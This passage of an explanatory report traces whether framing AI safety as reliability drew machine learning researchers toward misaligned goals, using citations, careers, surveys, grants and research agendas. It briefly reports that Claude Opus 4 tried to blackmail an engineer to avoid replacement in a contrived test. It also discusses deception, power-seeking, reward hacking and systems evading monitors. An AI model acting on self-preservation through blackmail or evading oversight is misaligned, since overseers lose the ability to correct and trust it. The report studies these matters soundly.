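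## Whether machine learning researchers came in: papers, citations, careers and surveys

Machine learning grew so quickly after 2015 that nearly every topic within it grew too. Suppose researchers had published 10,000 papers in 2015, 50 of them on safety, and 50,000 in 2020, 250 of them on safety. Safety research would have grown fivefold while its share of the field stayed at 0.5%, and the field's growth alone would explain the extra papers. A rise in share from 0.5% to 2% would need some other explanation, but the reliability framing would be only one possibility. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Either could have made researchers think harder about where the field was heading.

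The order in which researchers took up robustness and misaligned goals is a better test than publication totals, which don't show which came first. The bridge claim is that the reliability framing brought machine learning researchers to the problem of misaligned goals. If it is right, there should be researchers who worked on robustness first and on misaligned goals later. Someone who already worried about misaligned goals and then chose robustness because it was easier to test moved in the opposite direction.

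### Papers and citations

Thousands of later papers cite *Concrete Problems*, but no published study seems to show which of its five problems they take up. If the bridge claim is right, many of the citations should come from work on side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight. They should cluster instead around distributional shift and safe exploration, which already had their own literatures in 2016, if the dilution claim is right. Researchers would have to read the papers to classify them, since a paper can cite *Concrete Problems* in its opening paragraph to establish that safety matters and never mention it again.

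Methods can also move from one subject to the other without people doing so. The CoinRun experiments borrowed their games from research on generalization, as the bridge claim predicts, but the question they tested came from the older worry about misaligned goals.

*AI safety* (Juric et al., 2020), an early attempt to measure the field, found growth from 2015 on. It reported raw counts rather than shares, so its figures cannot separate the growth of safety research from the growth of machine learning. Its search also counted any paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, as a safety paper. Research on adversarial examples was under way before 2015, and much of it concerns image classifiers, which hardly have goals. There was still little work on reward hacking or on interruptibility, the question of whether people can halt a learning agent without teaching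 it to avoid interruption.

Robustness papers multiplied while papers about goals lagged behind, which seems to fit the dilution claim. But machine learning researchers had published very little on reward hacking before 2016, so even a small literature was an increase. Robustness could have displaced work on misaligned goals only if robustness researchers would otherwise have worked on that subject. Most specialists in adversarial examples would presumably have worked on some other part of machine learning.

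In a larger and more recent study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked how far AI safety has grown apart from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

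Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, but this figure seems to cover only collaborations among about half the people in their network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both if a collaboration across the divide counts once in the overall total and once for each camp. For every 100 collaborations within safety, there would then be 36 across the divide and 77 within ethics, so 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, would stay within one camp. This arithmetic leaves no room for "mixed" authors, whose combined papers match both keyword lists. They make up 51% of the network, which includes only people with at least two papers.

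Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the safety and ethics camps. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The abstract wrongly attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the table of results concerns authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from general patterns of co-authorship, and the divide between the camps adds less than two percentage points.

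Both results concern the gap between safety and ethics. Whether the study can also test the bridge and dilution claims depends on what Roytburg and Miller counted as safety. They drew their keywords from surveys of the field that cover the five problems of *Concrete Problems*, and sorted them into eight groups. The right-hand column below, added for this report, shows which subject each group mainly belongs to.

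| Keyword group | Some of the keywords | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic risk and loss of control | Corrigibility, shutdown problem, self-replication | Misaligned goals |
| Goal misalignment and instrumental goals | Reward hacking, power-seeking, self-preservation | Misaligned goals |
| Emergence, predictability and robustness | Distributional shift, out-of-distribution, AI robustness | Reliability |
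| Deception and evasion of oversight | AI deception, sandbagging, jailbreaking, prompt injection | Goals, and attacks by users |
| Safety evaluations and red teaming | Dangerous capabilities evaluation, testing, validation | Either |
| Catastrophic and existential outcomes | Existential risk, AI misuse, AI arms race | Long-term harm from any cause |
| Control strategies and safeguards | AI alignment research, guardrails, fail-safe | Either |
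| Interpretability and monitoring | Explainability, formal verification | Either |

A paper on classifiers under distributional shift and a paper on power-seeking both count as pure safety. If a robustness researcher began writing papers with someone who studies power-seeking, as the bridge claim predicts, the study would count this as collaboration within the safety camp, and therefore as a sign of insularity. If robustness papers replaced papers about goals, the safety total would stay the same. The data also begin in 2020, too late to show a change around 2016. Roytburg and Miller could get closer to an answer with their existing data by splitting the safety keywords into terms about reliability and terms about goals, then checking whether authors whose first papers match the reliability terms later publish papers that match the terms about goals.

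Roytburg and Miller's study shows that the term "AI safety" now covers both reliability and misaligned goals. In their instructions to the language model, they define AI safety as the technical challenge of making advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and they list value alignment and catastrophic risk alongside robustness. Their example of a qualifying paper is about making language models less likely to generate harmful content. Critics of the reliability framing could cite that definition as a sign of dilution, while supporters could cite the study's short history of the field, which begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that history, Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems* with turning Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda, and they connect the problem of side effects to Bostrom's paperclip machine.

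Only 3,483 papers, or 3.4% of those at the twelve conferences, matched safety keywords, with or without ethics keywords. Papers about misaligned goals must be a smaller share still. But conference proceedings may be the wrong place to look for them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports. The low count could mean that few people study misaligned goals, or that those who do publish elsewhere. Either would be some evidence against the bridge claim, because one would expect recruits from machine learning to publish at its conferences.

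### The order of events in careers

The six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* include some of the best-known names in AI safety. At least two of them, Amodei and Steinhardt, were not recruited by the reliability framing, so they are not evidence that it works. They already disagreed with Yudkowsky over tactics when they met him in October 2013, more than two years before the paper was published.

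Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu, which he joined in late 2014, about a year after the meeting with Yudkowsky. Going by that order of events, his worry about misaligned goals came before his work on speech recognisers. His account of how brittle speech recognisers first drew his interest is therefore not a clear example of a reliability problem leading a researcher to that worry. The account can still be accurate if he was describing how he came to these particular technical problems.

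It is harder to tell whether reliability research led Hendrycks to worry about misaligned goals. He published on out-of-distribution detection in 2016, and five years later he was lead author of the agenda that made "Alignment" one of its four headings. That order fits someone who was recruited through reliability work. But he also described interesting technical problems as a way to win over machine learning researchers. Someone with that plan already has the concern he hopes others will acquire, and Hendrycks's publications don't show when he acquired it.

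Nicholas Carlini fits the bridge claim better. He made his name by breaking other researchers' defences against adversarial examples, and in 2021 he joined Hendrycks, Schulman and Steinhardt in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which has a section on alignment. His case is weak, because robustness was another of the paper's four headings and a joint paper doesn't show which author cared about which part. Dietterich, the senior researcher who wrote about the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" with Horvitz, doesn't support either side, because the two of them discussed both good behaviour in unforeseen situations and loss of control in the same article.

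One possible recruit among so few names is weak evidence, and a longer list of converts might not be much better. People who change their research because of a new worry tend to explain why in essays and interviews. Those who worked on robustness in 2017 and still do have no such change to explain, so they are easy to overlook, but they must be counted to work out what proportion of robustness researchers moved on to misaligned goals. A fair test would follow everyone in a random sample of researchers who published on robustness in a given year.

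Research on how the field recruits suggests that many people came in by a different route. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four activities that sustain the AI safety community: web forums together with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student decides to work on the risks, takes a job building large language models, and spends evenings reading papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a very real path.

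The student in that story encounters the argument about misaligned goals before learning machine learning. If this path is common, much of the field's growth came from training worried people in machine learning, and less from persuading machine learning researchers to worry. However, Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe a community that grew up around the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Their work would not have covered a robustness researcher who drifted into alignment without joining that community.

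### Which arguments researchers like

Surveys show how machine learning researchers respond to different ways of presenting the danger, though they can't replace career histories. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), a pilot study, asked randomly selected researchers who had published at three leading conferences in 2021 to go through eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

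| Overall rank | Author | Subject | Position in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | How larger AI systems come to differ in kind, and ways of thinking about future ones | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | What about 100 AI researchers said in interviews about AI risk | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why researchers on language should engage with safety | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman | Common arguments about alignment | 8 |
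| 5 | Stuart Russell | Why optimising the wrong objective is dangerous | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Directions in alignment research | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce misaligned models | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 4 |

Small differences in rank mean little here. Steinhardt's posts got a mean liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk got 5.4, and a reader who ran a rough test found that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time. Gates and Burns grouped Gates with Bowman, and Schulman with Russell. The ranking shows more clearly that the researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. Their written comments repeatedly objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fears or existential risk, and several wanted empirical evidence. Gates and Burns concluded that the community needed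 more technical introductions and more collections of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

*Concrete Problems* is a collection of that kind, so the study supports the first half of the bridge claim, that machine learning researchers will consider safety work that looks like machine learning. The second half is that they then come to care about misaligned goals, but Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. On LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write, readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* argued about what would happen next. One pointed out that Steinhardt's winning posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. This reader guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn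 that alignment is a real area of research. Another remarked that people seemed to like safety arguments that leave out the safety concerns. A third thought that an uncontroversial introduction might set people thinking and make them more receptive to the argument about existential risk some months later. Their disagreement was a small version of the one between the dilution claim and the bridge claim, and nobody in the discussion had data to settle it.

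The ranking does not fully support the suspicion that researchers only like what avoids the subject. Gates's talk, which came second, is about alignment and existential risk throughout. It presents the subject through the opinions of other AI researchers, which may be why it was better received than Carlsmith's talk. Cotra explains misalignment in terms of deep learning but came seventh, so a technical setting was not enough by itself. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano all co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and finished first, fourth and sixth, so a connection with that paper was not enough either.

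The researchers could also see who had written what. A LessWrong reader proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, reasoning that an argument sounds speculative from a stranger but insightful from a respected colleague. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be time or money for such a test. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano in the middle. Tiredness probably doesn't explain their low scores, since Gates and Schulman came after them and did well, but reading Carlsmith before the other two may have affected how people read them.

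### What researchers know about misaligned goals

If *Concrete Problems* had carried the older concern into machine learning, its vocabulary would probably have spread there too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI how well they knew various terms. He had invited 1,090, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. About a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme under which he ran the survey.

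One of the terms was "scalable oversight", from the list of five in *Concrete Problems*. Some eight years after the paper, 58% of Field's respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Another was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's point about self-preservation and resources. There the figure was 63%. Among academics alone the figures were 63% and 70%. With 111 respondents, a difference of five points amounts to about six people. The term from a machine learning paper was hardly better known than the one from the older writing about superintelligence, and this counts against the idea that the reliability framing took the field's specific problems to a wide audience. (The abstract of Field's paper states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

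The general idea was better known. Of the respondents, 47% knew the "AI alignment problem" well or fairly well, and only a third had at most heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% of the respondents knew little or nothing of "empirical risk minimization", a standard name for choosing the model that makes the fewest or least costly errors on its training data, though most of them must do this regularly.

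Field also found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Respondents could consistently hold both views, and concern about catastrophe need not be concern about misaligned goals. In the free-text answers, one person named corporations that use AI unethically as the pressing risk, and another pointed to slow damage to society from false news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Opinion on misaligned goals was split. Just over half (51%) expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is the conclusion of Omohundro's argument, though fewer knew the name for it. Another 37% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own.

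Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. If so, teaching machine learning researchers AI safety's technical vocabulary would also change their opinions, which would explain how the bridge claim could work. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, and up to ten of them may have been the safety researchers, who almost all rejected that statement. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about oversight. And familiarity with the terms barely correlated with whether respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

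Field also ran an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three were warnings about technology, one each by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor AI more capable than people. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large immediate effect, and no text had one.

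Respondents found Russell's 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the most plausible of the four texts. Gates and Burns had also used it. Russell argues that a system optimising an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value, and that what it leaves out may be something people care about. This states the problem of misaligned goals in the language of computer science, without relying on distribution shift or rare events. The favourable response suggests that machine learning researchers may have needed a technical statement of the older worry from somebody they respected, in which case the reliability framing was not the only way to reach them. Neither the bridge claim nor the dilution claim allows for this possibility.

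AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine learning authors four times since 2016, asked a larger sample about Russell's version of the problem. According to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the third survey, 41% called it a "very important problem". Its author found it crazy that they did not rate it among the most important problems in the field. One answer in the discussion is that scientists call a problem important when they have a reasonable way to attack it, regardless of how grave its consequences are. If machine learning researchers judge importance that way, a paper that offers experiments on reward hacking could lead them to rate misaligned goals as a more important problem without changing their estimate of the danger.

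*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the third survey's 2,778 respondents broadly agreed that research aimed at minimising the risks of AI should have a higher priority. This may not support the bridge claim, because such research includes both making classifiers robust and preventing a takeover by machines with goals of their own. A respondent could want much more of one and none of the other.

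AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five major conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023, that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

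Machine learning researchers as a group therefore do not dismiss existential risk, though many seemed to in 2015. But the question does not specify what would cause the catastrophe, so people who fear terrorists or governments armed with AI can give a high figure without worrying about misaligned goals. The responses also don't show what changed opinion, and the timing of changes in another answer suggests it was not the reliability framing. AI Impacts asked in every round when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period of six years in which papers on robustness and safety were appearing. It then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a year of visible progress, and to 2042 in the latest round.

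Forecasts of what machines can do show how quickly researchers revise their views when AI systems improve, though they don't measure worry about those systems. If concern about risk jumped similarly after 2022, the improved systems would be a more natural explanation than a way of describing the problem that was by then seven years old. The survey might well have missed recruits, too. Portfolio notes that the researchers behind it think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences from which it drew its names.

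## What funders, laboratories and governments put on their agendas

Funders and laboratories decide what many researchers can afford to work on, and they usually write down what they intend to fund. If the bridge claim is right, institutions that adopted the language of reliability should have gone on to address misaligned goals, whereas if the dilution claim is right, they should have stopped at reliability. We can ask the same three questions of each agenda: whether it mentions existential risk, whether it treats misaligned goals as a separate problem, and how much of the work is about reliability.

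### The first grants

After the open letter of January 2015, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, and 37 received grants. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant with its title and amount. The amounts add up to $6.70 million, but the report gives the total as $7.1 million and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives it as $6.5 million.

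The titles are a poor guide to the projects. Ramana Kumar's "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning" sounds like a way of checking software. According to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Kumar was studying agents that rewrite themselves and need grounds for trusting the rewritten version, which is part of the older worry about superintelligence. Sorting by the summaries gives this count:

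| Subject of the project | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (robustness, verification, anomaly detection, security of learning systems) | 8 | $1.36 million |
| Goals (learning human values, keeping a system's goals stable, oversight) | 8 | $1.22 million |
| Ethical rules for machines, and systems that infer what a user intends | 5 | $0.82 million |
| Policy, forecasting, economics, transparency, meetings and education | 16 | $3.30 million |

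A few of these projects could go in another row, but no reasonable sorting puts reliability far ahead. If work on ethical rules and users' intentions counts as work on goals, goals lead reliability by 13 grants to 8. The largest research project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell's work on value alignment. MIRI received $250,000 for "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests", and Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre. In its first year, the new wording brought in money for the people most closely associated with the older concern about misaligned goals.

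The reliability projects were serious attempts to handle distribution shift. In his project on covariate shift, Brian Ziebart proposed that a system make the most pessimistic assumptions about new data that are consistent with its past experience. Dietterich wanted systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns", meaning things their designers had not anticipated. His algorithms would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful one that remained, and they would ask people for help when something unexpected came up. Plaut's cautious agent is a later, related idea.

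Percy Liang's project came closest to joining the two subjects. He named three obstacles to safe deployment. First, a self-driving system can do well on its tests without understanding the human values behind the behaviour its designers want. Second, a system tested under one set of conditions may do anything under new ones. Third, most systems can't detect when their assumptions no longer hold. The first obstacle belongs to the objective gap defined earlier, and the other two belong to the shift gap. Of the eight reliability summaries, only Liang's aims to address both gaps.

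### A funder's second thoughts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to the programme. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes the grant as mainly a way to help the field of AI safety grow. The funder also wanted to help choose the projects, and Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those received grants.

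After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy believed the programme had led AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do on safety and had made such work look more legitimate, though it was unsure how large these benefits were. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, which Open Philanthropy offered as a rough measure of researchers' exposure to the subject. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the programme and later became a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight other grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar without the money.

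In the same update, Open Philanthropy said it had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that address safety in name but "in practice continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". This is how dilution would happen, and Open Philanthropy reported it despite wanting the programme to succeed. Its complaint was about relabelled work, not about reliability as a subject. It contrasted such proposals with attempts to solve "open problems in AI control or reliability", so it regarded real progress on reliability as a success. It deliberately avoided naming most of the projects it was judging, so outsiders can't check whether relabelling was more common among the eight reliability grants than among the rest.

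### Money for adversarial robustness

The warning did not stop Open Philanthropy from funding reliability research. Its early thinking had covered both reliability and misaligned goals. GiveWell had named the "robustness, predictability, and goal-alignment" of advanced systems as things a philanthropist could fund, and had listed a powerful agent with misaligned values among the dangers. From 2021 on, Open Philanthropy supported a series of academics who work on adversarial examples. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announces many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* is a typical announcement, and records support for Robin Jia's research "as a means to improve AI safety".

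| Recipient | Lead researcher | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
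| UC Santa Cruz (2021) | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Arizona State (2022) | Chaowei Xiao | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Santa Cruz (2023) | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Good Ventures |

These nine grants total $4.05 million, about three times what the Future of Life Institute spent on reliability in 2015. The first seven announcements include the phrase about improving AI safety, but the last two, Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* and *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, mention only robustness in machine learning or AI systems. All nine fall under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, but the announcements don't explain how the work would reduce those risks.

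The connection is plausible. Designers who can't write down what people want may train a second model to estimate it and reward the main system for high estimates. The main system then gains by finding inputs that the estimator wrongly rates highly, as an attacker does with adversarial examples. A more robust estimator would narrow the objective gap. But most research on misclassified images is far from this use, and a grantee could do excellent work without considering it.

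This evidence doesn't show that robustness took money from work on goals. The nine grants are grouped here by a shared label, so their total doesn't measure the funder's overall priorities. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million, more than all nine grants combined, to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on value alignment.

The US government took up the reliability side of AI risk. In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had urged the National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language like the Future of Life Institute's in a call for proposals. An NSF officer had contacted him partly because of the 2015 open letter. The resulting call, from the Robust Intelligence programme, invited research on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" systems. In 2023 the NSF began a larger, $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems,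 partly funded by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its stated aim is to develop systems with learned components that engineers can show to be safe with a high level of confidence. Judging by that aim, nearly all of the programme is reliability work, and the NSF is the best example of an institution that adopted the language and went little further.

### Why the research agendas left out extinction

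In *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and other DeepMind safety researchers divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. This gave misaligned goals their own category, specification, which means making a system's purpose match what its designers want. The researchers distinguished the ideal specification (what the designers wish for), the design specification (the objective they actually build) and the revealed specification (what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour). A difference between the ideal and the design is close to the objective gap described earlier. Robustness covers distribution shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration, and assurance covers ways to inspect and interrupt a system.

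Existential risk plays no part in that division, which was normal according to Critch and Krueger (2020). In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. On its face, this is strong evidence that the restatement diluted concern, because five years later the original reason for concern seemed to have dropped out of the technical literature.

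The agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed include *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's 2014 *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI had been warning of human extinction for years and had no wish to play down the danger. If even its technical agenda lacked a long discussion of existential risk, the reliability framing can't be the only cause of the omission. Technical agendas tend to describe problems and methods, while the reasons for caring about them usually appear in books and essays.

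Critch and Krueger suggested four explanations of their own:

- Existential safety involves so many people, now and in the future, that it is a hard objective for any one researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no habit of discussing the possible harms of their work in their publications.
- Most work that might bear on existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and authors use the smaller problems because they are more concrete.
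- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

The last two describe tact, or at least convenience. An author who expects colleagues to think of killer robots has reason to write about cleaning robots instead, as Amodei and colleagues openly did in 2016. Critch and Krueger did not object to present-day examples, and called the overlap with smaller problems "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to collaboration. But they warned that a safety technique that works on present systems and fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

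Critch and Krueger's own agenda is about existential risk. It centres on what they call prepotent AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. They see misaligned prepotent AI as the main source of danger. Of their 29 research directions, only the first 12 concern one human party dealing with one AI system, and these include reliability topics such as getting a system to report its confidence accurately. The other 17 involve several parties or several systems. They were thus moving away from the picture of a single machine with a wrong goal, but the reliability framing had little influence on this shift.

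The preface is therefore better evidence that earlier agendas were tactful than that they diluted the concern about misaligned goals. They lacked a long account of the stakes, but most of them described the problem of wrong objectives, and DeepMind put it first. Still, readers could miss the stakes whether tact or neglect kept the account short. A student who learned the field from DeepMind's division of it in 2018 could have chosen robustness as one respectable option among several, without knowing that some of the people behind such agendas feared for human survival. Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, so their openness doesn't show that other machine learning researchers had become more willing to listen.

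### Four areas and a formula

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. They defined it as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They argued for it in engineering terms, citing Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. Boeing had hurried to keep up with a competitor, and the plane's flaws killed 346 people.

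Hendrycks and colleagues used alignment to cover models that represent human values and pursue them safely, but they put part of the subject under robustness. They urged robustness researchers to go beyond image classification and study "competent errors", in which an agent uses its skills to carry out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. This is goal misgeneralization, presented to robustness researchers as a natural next problem, which is the kind of overture the bridge claim predicts. However, the example is so mild that a reader could take up the problem without learning why anyone found such errors alarming.

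A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, presented almost the same four areas as ways to reduce existential risk. External safety became systemic safety, which covers matters such as malicious use and poor decision-making in institutions. They borrowed a formula from the analysis of industrial hazards:

risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard

At a chemical plant, the hazard is the chemicals, exposure depends on how many people live nearby, and protective clothing makes workers less vulnerable. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched each area of research to the terms of the formula. Robustness makes systems less vulnerable, and monitoring reduces exposure by revealing hazards early. Alignment reduces hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

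The formula gives reliability researchers a reason to think of their work as protection against catastrophe, and it keeps misaligned goals distinct by placing them in the hazard term. It is less clear about how the terms affect one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that "×" only indicates interaction, but readers will naturally treat it as multiplication, so that halving exposure halves the risk. Better monitoring could do that for a chemical leak, but a system pursuing a wrong goal might respond by finding places the monitors don't cover, which would raise exposure again.

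They also divided the whole product by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a very capable system, that ability may be zero, and the risk then has no upper limit. For this reason they wanted reliability to keep on improving, and they measured it in "nines":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of success, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. In the earlier comparison, the agent with a wrong goal would need 2.7 nines to do as little harm as the stalling agent does with one. The formula for k does not account for this difference.

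Hendrycks and Mazeika made up for this by describing the failures themselves. They listed eight speculative hazards, including deception, power-seeking, and the pursuit of a faulty measure of what people value. Their running example was anomaly detection, a standard topic in reliability. They thought it could help catch systems that game a faulty objective and "could possibly help detect AI deception" in the future. They also wrote that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing existential risk, and seem to cite the 2021 agenda as an example. If so, the motive already existed in 2021, and Hendrycks only made it explicit in 2022. The balance between reliability and goals changed little between the two papers.

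### Governments and laboratories after ChatGPT

Among large laboratories, OpenAI stated the older concern about misaligned goals most plainly. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction, and that nobody knew how to steer or control such a system. OpenAI promised their new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Leike later complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left.

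Since 2025, Anthropic has published alignment assessments with its major models. In a contrived test for the first assessment, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face combines the two vocabularies, referring to both rare conditions and rewards given in training. Both companies now report misalignment as something their own staff have observed and have to deal with.

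In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. The change reduced its attention to present social harms but left misaligned goals on its agenda. It continued its research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions.

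The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by about 30 governments, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It divides malfunctions into "reliability challenges", in which systems invent facts, write faulty code or give misleading advice, and "loss of control", in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The label "malfunction" fits loss of control badly, because Bostrom's argument does not require a malfunction.

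The answers to the three questions, in date order, look like this:

| Agenda | Existential risk | Misaligned goals as a separate problem | Reliability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | In some project summaries | Yes, in at least 8 of 37 grants | 8 of 37 grants |
| DeepMind's division, 2018 | Not part of the division | Yes, under specification | Robustness, and some of assurance |
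| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Yes, the main subject | Yes | A few of 29 directions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | "Long-term and long-tail risks" | Yes, though competent errors come under robustness | Robustness and much of monitoring |
| Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, from 2021 | Only through the wider programme | No | All nine |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Yes, the main subject | Yes, as part of the hazard | Robustness and much of monitoring |
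| NSF programme, 2023 | Not in its stated aim | Not in its stated aim | Nearly all |
| UK institute, after 2025 | Through work on loss of control | Yes, with its own fund | Secondary to security |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | As a disputed outcome of loss of control | Mostly under loss of control | One of two kinds of malfunction |

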